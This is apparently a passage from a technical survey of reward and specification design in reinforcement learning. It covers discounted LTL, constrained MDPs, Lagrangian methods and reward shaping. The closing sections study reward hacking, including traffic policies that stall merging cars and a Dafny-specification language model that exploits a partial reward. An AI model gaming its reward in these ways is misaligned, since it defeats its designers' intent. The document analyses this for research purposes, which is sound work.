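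The long route is clearly better for "eventually reach the goal". But with γ = 0.99 its return is 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.370, while the risky route's is 0.5. The long route has the higher return only if γ⁹⁹ > 0.5, so γ has to exceed about 0.993. Other routes need other values:

| Length of the sure route | Success probability of the one-step route | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.9930 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 0.9993 |
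| 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.99999 |

De Lellis and colleagues used the same effect to enforce a deadline. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so here the effect is an error.

A designer who knew both routes could just pick a high enough γ. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, give an example in which the right choice depends on a probability that the learner has yet to discover. One action again reaches the goal half the time and fails for good otherwise. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the controller moves on to the goal with probability ε at each step, as if behind a door that opens at random. Waiting always succeeds in the end. With a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, the returns are

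$$\text{gamble: }\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)},\qquad \text{wait: }\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^{2}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}$$

and waiting has the higher return only if γ > 1/(1 + ε). With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy gambles whenever the door's chance of opening is below about 1% per step. The designer has to set γ before training, and the learner can estimate ε only during training.

### No discounted reward works for every set of probabilities

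Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that there is a plant layout for which no discounted reward machine is correct for all transition probabilities. Whichever reward machine and discount factor γ the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which a policy can earn the most discounted reward without maximising the probability of reaching the goal.

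In their layout, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to a waiting state. Suppose first that action 1 always reaches the goal and the agent can never leave the waiting state. Then action 1 is the only right choice, so the reward has to give it a higher return, by some margin m. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t are together worth at most m/2.

Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that action 1 fails very rarely and the waiting state leads to the goal with such a small chance per step that the controller almost certainly waits longer than t steps. Action 2 is now the right choice, because it eventually reaches the goal with certainty and action 1 does not. But the two returns have moved by less than m in total, so action 1 still has the higher return.

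The proof does not depend on the size of the reward machine, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues note that it adapts easily to "never" requirements. Massiani and colleagues' use of finite penalties does not contradict this result, because they assume a deterministic plant and a known limit on the time to failure. If the designer knows the probabilities, a suitable γ exists.

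### Which formulas a learner can master with finite data

Besides the difficulty with discounting, LTL limits what a learning method can guarantee. A method has a *PAC* guarantee ("probably approximately correct") if a known number of samples is enough to find, with high probability, a policy close to the best one. This number may depend on the size of the plant, the formula and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities. Such methods exist for discounted rewards, but Yang and colleagues proved that for LTL they exist only for *finitary* formulas, where the first H steps of any run are enough to tell whether it satisfies the formula, for some fixed H.

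Their proof uses two plants that a learner can't tell apart. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise both leave the state unchanged. In the second plant the actions are swapped. Until the learner has seen the state change, it can only guess which plant it has, and on one of the two it will guess wrong at least half the time. The chance of seeing no change in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the probability of a bad policy below δ, the learner therefore needs

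$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary, including "never" requirements. They also ran existing LTL algorithms on this plant with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

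The theorem is less of an obstacle to engineers than it may seem. If p is one in a million and the robot has 1,000 steps, choosing the right action over the wrong one raises the probability of success only from zero to 0.1%. An effect that is too rare to find in training therefore hardly matters in use. The pendulum's requirement is finitary because the first 1,000 steps decide it, so the theorem allows a guarantee once the designer has divided the states and torques into finitely many values.

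### Changing the objective

Some ways round these results replace the discounted reward with something else. The two routes score as follows under the main alternatives:

| Objective | Sure route, 100 steps | Risky route, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival, γ = 0.99 | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| Reward on arrival, γ = 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.500 |
| Average reward per step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success by step 150, rewarded at step 150, γ = 0.99 | 0.224 | 0.112 |
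| Success by step 50, rewarded at step 50, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Discounted logic, λ = 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.495 |

Jothimurugan and colleagues report a 2020 result by Bozkurt and colleagues that, for any LTL formula and any given plant, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 makes the translation correct. To choose γ, the designer has to know enough about the plant's probabilities. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers existing methods with such guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to set their key parameters and they need too many samples. Choosing an extremely high γ to be safe increases the number of samples needed, since values then take longer to converge.

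**Average reward.** If the robot earns 1 for every step after it reaches the goal, its long-run average reward per step is 1 on the route that is certain to get there, however long that route is. Alur and colleagues showed that a simple reward machine with average rewards correctly expresses "eventually" and "never" on every plant.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) extended this to all LTL formulas, but the reward still needs memory. In the paper's example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. The average reward depends only on the endless drive after the visit, so without memory in the reward, a car that never stops for petrol earns just as much.

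Their reward machine also has to discourage idling. Suppose a robot must return to its charger repeatedly, and can wait in the hall or drive to the charger and back. If every step in the hall or at the charger earned 1, waiting in the hall forever would earn the highest possible average reward. The machine therefore fixes one action for each state, here "drive to the charger" in the hall, and stops the rewards if the robot does anything else.

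If the designer knows which transitions are possible, this machine is about as large as the automaton. Otherwise it has to record which transitions have occurred so far, and each possible transition doubles the number of possible records. With 30 transitions, there could be about a billion possible records.

Le and colleagues learn from average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems. Round k uses γ = 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy is optimal. In the two-route example, γ passes the threshold in round 144. But someone running the method on an unknown plant could not tell from which round the policies stay optimal, and Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general stopping rule. Average reward also doesn't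 depend on speed, so a route of a million steps scores as well as one of 100.

If the designer can set a deadline of H steps, a simple solution is to give a reward of 1 at step H if the run has satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise, as Jothimurugan and colleagues do. Every successful run is then discounted equally, so the reward ranks policies correctly for any γ. The sure route is better with a deadline of 150 steps, and the risky route is correctly ranked higher with a deadline of 50.

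The state has to include a clock as well as the automaton's current state, and the learner gets no reward until the end. Some formulas also lose their meaning on finite runs. For example, "again and again at the charger" and "eventually always at the charger" both reduce to being at the charger on the last step.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds discounting into the logic. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "p and q" gets the lower of the two scores. This makes PAC learning possible for every formula. If all operators share the same λ, a discounted reward machine can express the formula exactly, but if they use different values, the optimal policy may need infinite memory.

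Discounting the formula changes the requirement. With λ = 0.99, a robot that reaches its goal at step 10 and touches C at step 200 scores 0.866, the lower of 0.904 for reaching the goal and 0.866 for avoiding C. A robot that reaches the goal at step 100 and never touches C scores only 0.366. The method suits requirements where earlier success and later failure really are better, but not requirements that something must never happen.

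### Learning reachability without rewards

A designer can keep the original formula and still get a PAC guarantee by supplying a fact about the plant, commonly a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 and an action leaves the state unchanged in all 299 attempts, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never changes that state. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other facts that serve the same purpose, such as which transitions are possible or how quickly the plant settles into its long-run behaviour.

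Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, turn this approach into a method that needs no such fact, by guessing the limit and halving the guess in every stage. Stage k assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2^k and aims for an error of at most 1/2^k with a failure probability of 1/2^k. Each stage has four steps:

1. Run the simulator and count how often each action leads to each state.
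2. Turn the counts into cautious lower estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. Compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal from each state. Groups of states in which the controller could circle for ever have to be merged first, because otherwise the bounds may never meet.
4. Choose the actions with the best upper bounds, and mostly follow them in the next stage.

No reward or discount factor appears anywhere, since the method estimates the probability of reaching the goal directly.

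If the smallest probability is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, so each stage's guarantee holds from there. A finite plant has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than that gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the method eventually produces only optimal policies.

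Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap from below, but for a plant with 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is only about 10⁻⁵⁸. The permitted error doesn't get that small until stage 193. In practice the method was much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policy's success probability stopped changing at stage 2 in the median case. The bounds took far longer and began to converge only around stage 16 on one benchmark, so a user would have had a good policy long before having evidence that it was good. At least one benchmark tests very little, because its best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

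The method also works for general LTL formulas, not only for reaching a goal. For these, the controller has to reach the part of the product from which it can satisfy the formula with certainty, and that part depends only on which transitions are possible. The method's main limitation is that it stores a model of every state and action, so it does not yet work with the neural networks that large plants require.

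### Shaping along the automaton

A reward of 1 for completing the formula is sparse, especially if the formula has many stages. The automaton offers a natural potential, the number of transitions still needed to finish. Lavaei and colleagues let d be this number and d₀ its value at the start. For states from which the automaton can no longer finish, they set d to d_max, one more than the largest finite distance. The potential is 1 at the finish and

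$$P(d)=\kappa\,\frac{d_0-d}{d_{max}-1}$$

elsewhere, where the designer chooses κ. The reward for each move is the plain change in potential, without discounting.

For the delivery robot, d₀ is 2 and d_max is 3. The potential is 0 at the start, κ/2 after reaching A, 1 after reaching B and −κ/2 after touching C. The robot therefore earns κ/2 for reaching A and 1 − κ/2 for then reaching B.

This differs from ordinary potential shaping because unsuccessful runs end with different amounts of shaping reward. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise touches C, while another succeeds 89% of the time and otherwise gets stuck after A. Their returns are 0.90 − 0.05κ and 0.89 + 0.055κ, so the worse policy has the higher return if κ is more than about 0.095.

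Lavaei and colleagues' correctness theorem states that for every product there is a positive κ\* such that any positive κ below it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The potentials of unsuccessful runs differ by at most κ, so shaping can't reverse a difference in success probability greater than κ. Any κ smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best is therefore safe. (If two policies succeed equally often, the shaped reward may still favour the one that gets further when it fails. This can remove an optimal policy from the set but can't add a wrong one.)

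The gap depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer can't compute κ\* or the right γ in advance. Grześ's correction avoids the problem by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. With this correction, κ can be any size as long as the reward of 1 for success is separate. Lavaei and colleagues describe shaped rewards as crucial in their largest case, a seven-variable model of a BMW car, but they expect the best potential to vary from plant to plant.

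Counting automaton transitions can also mislead a learner, because the automaton doesn't represent which movements the plant allows. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that has to visit either of two corners and then go to B, where only the first corner has a direct path to B. In the automaton, both corners are one transition from the finish, so a learner may choose the wrong one. Their algorithm, DiRL, splits the requirement into a graph of smaller tasks of the form "get from this region to that one while avoiding these states". It trains a policy for each task, estimates how often each succeeds and picks the path with the highest product of success rates. If the robot reaches the first corner with probability 0.95 and B from there with probability 0.9, that path scores 0.855, while the path through the other corner scores 0. DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy,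 but it learned robotic pick-and-place tasks with fewer than 400,000 samples.

### Refining the requirement automatically

Splitting the requirement into tasks also shows where learning fails. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which a robot has to cross a set of nine rooms by way of a middle region, part of which is a trap with no way out. The requirement is correct, but entering the trap completes the first task, and the robot then fails the second.

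Their system, AutoSpec, looks for tasks whose learned policy succeeds less often than the user demands. It tries four repairs in order and keeps the first that raises the success rate above the user's threshold:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and remove from the safe region the places where runs went wrong.
2. Add a waypoint between the start and the target.
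3. Remove the starting states from which the policy failed, so that the previous task has to end somewhere better.
4. Add another path to the target through regions already in the graph.

In the nine rooms, AutoSpec cuts the trap out of the middle region, and the first task now has to end outside it.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every repair is *sound*, meaning that any run that satisfies the refined requirement also satisfies the original. This holds for the first three repairs because shrinking a region or adding a stop can only rule out runs. They report that existing algorithms, when combined with AutoSpec, learned tasks from coarse requirements that those algorithms could not handle alone.

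Any policy that meets the refined requirement also meets the original, but the refined requirement may exclude the best policy for the original, for example if early runs missed a useful part of the target region. The refined requirement also inherits any mistake in the original. If the designer forgot to mention the wet floor, AutoSpec is unlikely to add it unless the robot's runs fail there.

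## Combining several requirements in one reward

Most controllers have to meet several requirements at once. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) lists seven for a self-driving car on a walled track. The car must never hit a wall, and it must complete a lap within a time limit. It should also keep to the centre of the track, stay above a minimum speed and below a maximum, steer gently and change its controls smoothly. These requirements can conflict. For example, a car that never drops below the minimum speed and never steers sharply can't get round a tight bend.

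The usual approach is to write a reward for each requirement and add them up with weights:

$$R=w_1R_1+w_2R_2+\dots+w_kR_k$$

The weights set a fixed trade-off between requirements. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for each second of lap time. One extra crash per 100 laps then adds the same penalty as one extra second per lap, so the car should accept the extra crash if doing so saves two seconds per lap. This trade-off is the same whether the car crashes on 1 lap in 1,000 or on every other lap, and the weights do not limit how many crashes are acceptable.

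Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that weights are a poor way to impose firm requirements. Designers have to find the right weight by trial and error, and each attempt takes a full training run. In one example, the search for a weight that would set at least half of a neural network's parameters to zero took seven runs. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas a change to a stated limit is obvious.

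### Rankings that only a weighted sum can produce

Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. Their theorem is about the ranking of policies. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as some combination of k rewards, then a weighted sum of those k rewards also gives that ranking.

Let J₁, …, J_k be a policy's expected returns under the separate rewards. If the ranking of policies under the combined reward depends only on these scores, then the expected return under that reward must be a weighted sum of the J_i, plus a constant. This follows because expected return is linear in a policy's discounted visit counts. Two policies with the same scores must tie, so any change in the visit counts that leaves every J_i unchanged must also leave the combined return unchanged. The weighted sum then follows from a standard fact of linear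 algebra. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individual preferences into group preferences.

The theorem rules out strict priority, where any gain in safety outweighs any loss of speed. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on speed. A policy that scores 0.0005 higher on safety but 1 lower on speed then ranks lower, although strict priority requires it to rank higher. A larger safety weight would rank this pair correctly but would still misrank some pairs with closer safety scores. Such pairs exist because randomised policies can have any score between those of deterministic ones.

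A weighted sum of the objectives also can't rank policies by their worst score. Suppose policy A scores 1 and 0 on two objectives, policy B scores 0 and 1, and a policy that picks A or B with equal probability scores 0.5 on both on average. This mixture has the best worst score, but its weighted sum is the average of A's and B's, so it can't exceed both.

Engineers often want to maximise one score while keeping another above a threshold, such as maximising speed with a minimum level of safety. Among policies that meet the threshold, only speed matters, so a reward that adds weighted speed and safety scores would need zero weight on safety. Among policies that miss it, Skalse and Abate rank by safety alone, so the same reward would need zero weight on speed. No one weighting can therefore produce the full ranking, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

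These results concern the ranking of all policies, but weights can do more if only the optimal policy has to be right. On a finite plant, if every deterministic policy outside the safest group scores at least 0.01 lower on safety, and speed scores span a range of 1, then giving safety more than 100 times the weight of speed makes the optimal policy the fastest of the safest ones, as strict priority requires. The learned policy may still fall short of the optimum, and the weighted sum can then give the worse of two imperfect policies a higher score. When requirements are combined through thresholds or worst cases, weights may fail even at the optimum, because the best policy may have to randomise.

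### Constrained problems and the price of a violation

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the requirements separate. It asks for the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected total cost J_C is at most a limit d. The cost might count collisions, for example. The standard method turns this into an ordinary problem by subtracting a charge for exceeding the limit:

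$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising an ordinary reward, R minus λ times the cost.

In a finite problem, some penalty weight λ\* makes the highest value of L equal the best return that any compliant policy can achieve. Every best compliant policy is then optimal for the penalized reward, but other policies may be optimal too. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which every policy is optimal.

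A controller in a safe state can wait, which earns 0, or jump, which earns 1 but leads to failure on the next step. With γ = 0.1, this failure adds 0.1 to the discounted risk, but the requirement permits only 0.01. The best compliant policy therefore jumps with probability 0.1 and has a return of 0.1.

Now let the designer replace the limit with a penalty p for failure. Jumping is worth 1 − 0.1p, so a policy that jumps with probability q is worth q(1 − 0.1p):

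| Penalty | Never jump | Jump with probability 0.1 (required) | Always jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

If the penalty weight is below 10, the optimal policy always jumps and takes ten times the permitted risk. If it is above 10, the optimal policy never jumps and gets none of the return that the risk limit allows. At exactly 10, L = q − 10(0.1q − 0.01) = 0.1 for every q. The weight is correct in the sense that this value is the best permitted return. But every policy is then optimal, including the one that always jumps, so the reward doesn't identify the required policy.

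(These numbers treat the jump as a single decision, as Massiani and colleagues do. If the controller faces the choice again at every step, it may jump with probability 1/11 each time. It is then certain to fail eventually, because late failures add almost nothing to a discounted risk.)

Constrained problems often require randomness, which a reward can't enforce, as with rock, paper and scissors.

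A limit of zero risk avoids this problem because it applies to every trajectory. It rules out the actions that leave the viability kernel, leaving an ordinary problem with a deterministic solution. In the example, it rules out jumping, and any penalty above 10 has the same effect. A large enough penalty therefore works for zero risk but not, in general, for a small permitted risk.

The difficulty also arises without any failures. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets the requirement.

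Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the optimal policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If λ₁ is above both 1 and λ₂, the agent stays in the first region forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies are equally good. A deterministic policy with memory would be enough, since the agent could go to each region in turn and stay there for two steps.

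### Changing the multiplier during training

Since designers rarely know the right price, many algorithms adjust it as they learn:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

In the jumping example, suppose the learner finds the optimal policy for each penalty weight before updating the weight. When the weight is below 10, the policy always jumps and exceeds the limit by 0.09, so the weight rises by 0.09η. When the weight is above 10, the policy never jumps, and the weight falls by 0.01η. Over many rounds, the controller jumps in about one round out of ten, which is the correct average. But the policy left when training stops either always jumps or never does.

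Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every round uses an optimal policy for the current multipliers, the sequence of trajectories meets the constraints in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far each constraint's reward can be from its target. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin. The result gives no guarantee for the policy from any single round.

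Their solution is to train one policy that takes the multipliers λ as part of its state, and to keep updating λ after deployment. In the monitoring task, a region's multiplier grows while the agent neglects that region, so it records the shortfall. In a larger simulation with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. A standard method that updated the policy and multiplier together took about 8,000 rollouts to change its behaviour after the multiplier crossed the threshold, because it had to relearn the policy.

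This guarantee suits a patrol robot, which can later make up for neglecting a region. It is much less useful for keeping a drone from crashing, because a single crash would destroy the drone.

### Other ways to enforce a limit

A designer can penalize only the part of the average risk that exceeds the limit. In the example, the objective becomes q − c·max(0, 0.1q − 0.01). For any c above 10, its only maximum is at q = 0.1, the required policy. *CSPO* notes that a finite coefficient can give the exact solution only for certain penalties with a kink, and that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite coefficient. Squaring the excess here gives q = 0.1 + 50/c, so the controller still jumps 15% of the time even at c = 1,000. Both penalties depend on the policy's average risk, so neither is a Markov reward, and the learner has to estimate that average.

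A designer can also add the remaining budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues do with damage. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) records the exact cost so far and reduces the reward when a run exceeds its limit. The learner can then attribute a violation to the steps that caused it, which is harder when the penalty applies only to an average.

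The size of the penalty varies between methods. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is used up. The 2026 method instead uses differences of a potential that depends on the budget. These differences stay bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on the total violation.

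*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a third version, by Jiang and colleagues, that penalizes the whole accumulated cost at the step that breaks the limit. With a limit of five collisions, the first five bring no penalty and the sixth brings a penalty for all six. The method divides this penalty by γ^t to undo the discounting. The reward therefore jumps at the limit, and the value function has to approximate that jump.

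These budgets apply to every run, not to the average over runs. In the jumping example, one failure uses 0.1 of the budget, so a budget of 0.01 rules out jumping.

Algorithms can also handle priorities directly. On a small plant with a known model, the designer can keep only the actions that are optimal for the most important reward, then choose among them to maximise the next reward. This gives strict priority without weights. With learned values, exact ties are rare, so the designer has to decide how close to optimal an action must be to be kept.

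Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority and for thresholds. They also suggest a more general method but leave it to future work. If a smooth function U(J₁, …, J_k) measures how good a combination of scores is, a policy-gradient learner can increase U directly. By the chain rule, each update is the same as for a weighted sum, except that the weights depend on the current scores. For example, a smooth version of the worst-case rule would put most of the weight on the lowest current score.

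### Hierarchical shaping for safety, target and comfort

Berducci and colleagues build priorities into a potential function. In the driving task, avoiding walls is the safety requirement, completing the lap is the target, and the other five requirements concern comfort. The potential is

$$\Psi=s+s\,t+s\,t\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4+c_5)$$

where s is 1 if the car is clear of the walls and 0 otherwise, t is the fraction of the lap completed, and each c runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the car meets a comfort requirement. A safe car halfway round with a comfort total of 4 has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If its comfort total drops to 2, the potential falls to 2.5, and if it hits a wall, the potential falls to 0.

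The basic reward is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise. A run ends when the car finishes, crashes or runs out of time. At every step, the method adds the change in Ψ to this reward. Berducci and colleagues use the potential-based theorem to show that the optimal policy for the basic reward stays optimal with this addition.

However, this guarantee concerns only the constructed reward, which doesn't express the seven requirements. Comfort appears only in the potential, so a smooth lap and a jerky one receive the same basic reward. Safety has no priority over the target either, because a crash is penalized no more than running out of time. A car that finishes 95% of its laps and crashes on the rest scores higher than one that finishes 90% and never crashes.

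The proof also leaves out the potential that remains when a run ends, which counts towards the return. A car that completes 90% of the lap in perfect comfort before time runs out ends with a potential of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.4. A car that finishes with a comfort total of 3 ends with a potential of 5 and earns 1 for the lap, for a total of 6, so the car that didn't finish gets the higher shaped return. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, restores the guarantee, but comfort then has no effect on which policies are optimal.

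The method nevertheless trained good controllers. An earlier version, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), compares it with a sum that gives safety, target and comfort weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and with rewards designed by experts. The table gives the percentage of test runs that met both the safety and the target requirements:

| Task | Hierarchical | Weighted sum | Expert reward |
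|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Following another car | 99 | 81 | 97 |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 91 | 91 | 72 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 96 | 43 | 99 |
| Two-legged walker, obstacles | 85 | 3 | 29 |

The hierarchy helped most on the walking tasks, while the weighted sum did about as well on two of the others. The weights were fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully tuned sum would have done. In the 2025 version, Berducci and colleagues also ran the driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars.

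With the comfort requirements included, the simulated car stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, and its controls were smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%. But it stayed above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%.

The theorem doesn't explain this improvement. With the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.99, the basic reward favours the fastest lap, however uncomfortable it is. The comfort terms must therefore have either influenced a learner that had not reached the optimum or changed the optimum itself. They could have changed the optimum because the method adds plain changes in potential, without the discount factor. A designer who wants the optimal policy to be comfortable should include comfort in the basic reward.

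### Penalties and constraints in recent experiments

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weight works, even though the solution involves no randomness. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52. When sin x is instead added to the objective with a fixed weight, a weight below 1 puts the minimum at π/2, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 puts it at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. Adjusting the weight during optimisation found the solution at every limit they tested, provided the update rule had enough damping.

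In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a team of agents had to collect data and then move to assigned end positions. The study ran three versions of the reward 30 times each with the same learning algorithm. With a Lagrange multiplier on the end condition, the agents took 18.1 steps on average. They took 27.8 with no penalty for missing the end positions and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty, so the large penalty did worse than no penalty.

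An adjustable multiplier doesn't reliably meet its limit, however. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of setting it on eight simulated safety tasks. One was the best fixed value from a sweep of 25 between 0.1 and 10. Another was the update rule above. The last was a *PID* rule, which also responds to the current size of the violation and, in general, to how fast the cost is rising, in order to reduce oscillation. The table shows on how many of the four navigation tasks the average cost over ten runs stayed within the limit:

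| Multiplier | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Standard update | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| PID update | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Some of the misses were small, such as a cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, but others were large. On one task with a limit of 10, the PID rule's return was more than three times that of the standard update, but its cost was 27.5. Comparing returns alone would have made the PID rule look best. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and recommend testing each one at several limits.

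Changing a fixed weight may also have little effect on the learned policy. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of simulated tutoring systems, warns that with a weighted penalty, the optimal policy can still exploit the reward for keeping students engaged. In its larger experiments, raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 5 made no difference.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the study added a weighted lava penalty to the reward before computing how much better each run was than others in its group, even a weight of 0.01 reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum. Normalisation within the group may explain this, since it can make a penalty's size almost irrelevant, as with the pendulum's exit penalty. The agent reached the goal more often when the study made the comparison separately for each reward and applied the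 weights afterwards.

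## Finding where the reward departs from what was intended

A reward can match a written requirement exactly and still produce an unwanted controller, because the requirement left something out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from traffic control. In the simulation, most cars drive like humans and a learned policy controls the rest, including cars that have to merge onto a highway. The aim was short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small policy networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp.

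Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 slow down to 24 metres per second. If it stays put, 19 cars drive at 26 and one at 0, for an average of 24.7, so keeping it on the ramp gives a higher reward. If the written requirement was a high average speed, the reward matched it and training worked, but the requirement didn't capture what was intended.

The same thing can happen when training language models. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier proves that a program meets its specification. Other programs rely on the specification, so it should describe what the program does. But the specification "ensures true" passes for any program and describes nothing. If the requirement is only that the verifier accepts the result, this specification meets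 it, and the error is again in how the intention was turned into a requirement.

Huang and colleagues give output a reward of 0.05 if it can be read as Dafny code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it passes the verifier. With only these terms, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20. They therefore give empty specifications a reward of 0, and give up to another 0.50 to specifications that reject outputs the program could never produce. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification "the result is at least as large as every element" is true but would allow 100 as the answer for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

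They did observe an exploit when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the points for verification. The model's specifications rejected 29% of the impossible outputs, up from 22% with the full reward, but passed the verifier less often than before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject every impossible output by rejecting all outputs, including correct ones. The requirement still included verification but the reward did not, so the fault was in how the requirement was translated into a reward.

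### Why two rewards rarely agree on every policy

The reward used in training is often called a *proxy*, and the reward that would express the intention is called the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* means that optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

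$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking if the robot's choices are deterministic, but it can if they are random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 under the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores lower under the proxy, at 0, but is worth more to the owner, at 1.

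Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies can randomise, two unhackable rewards rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest when the controller can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run. One policy is then best under both rewards and another is worst under both. The controller can mix them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any policy π and either reward, some λ gives the mixture the same return as π. If that λ were 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would beat π under the first and lose to it under the second, which would make the rewards hackable. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every π, so the rankings are the same.

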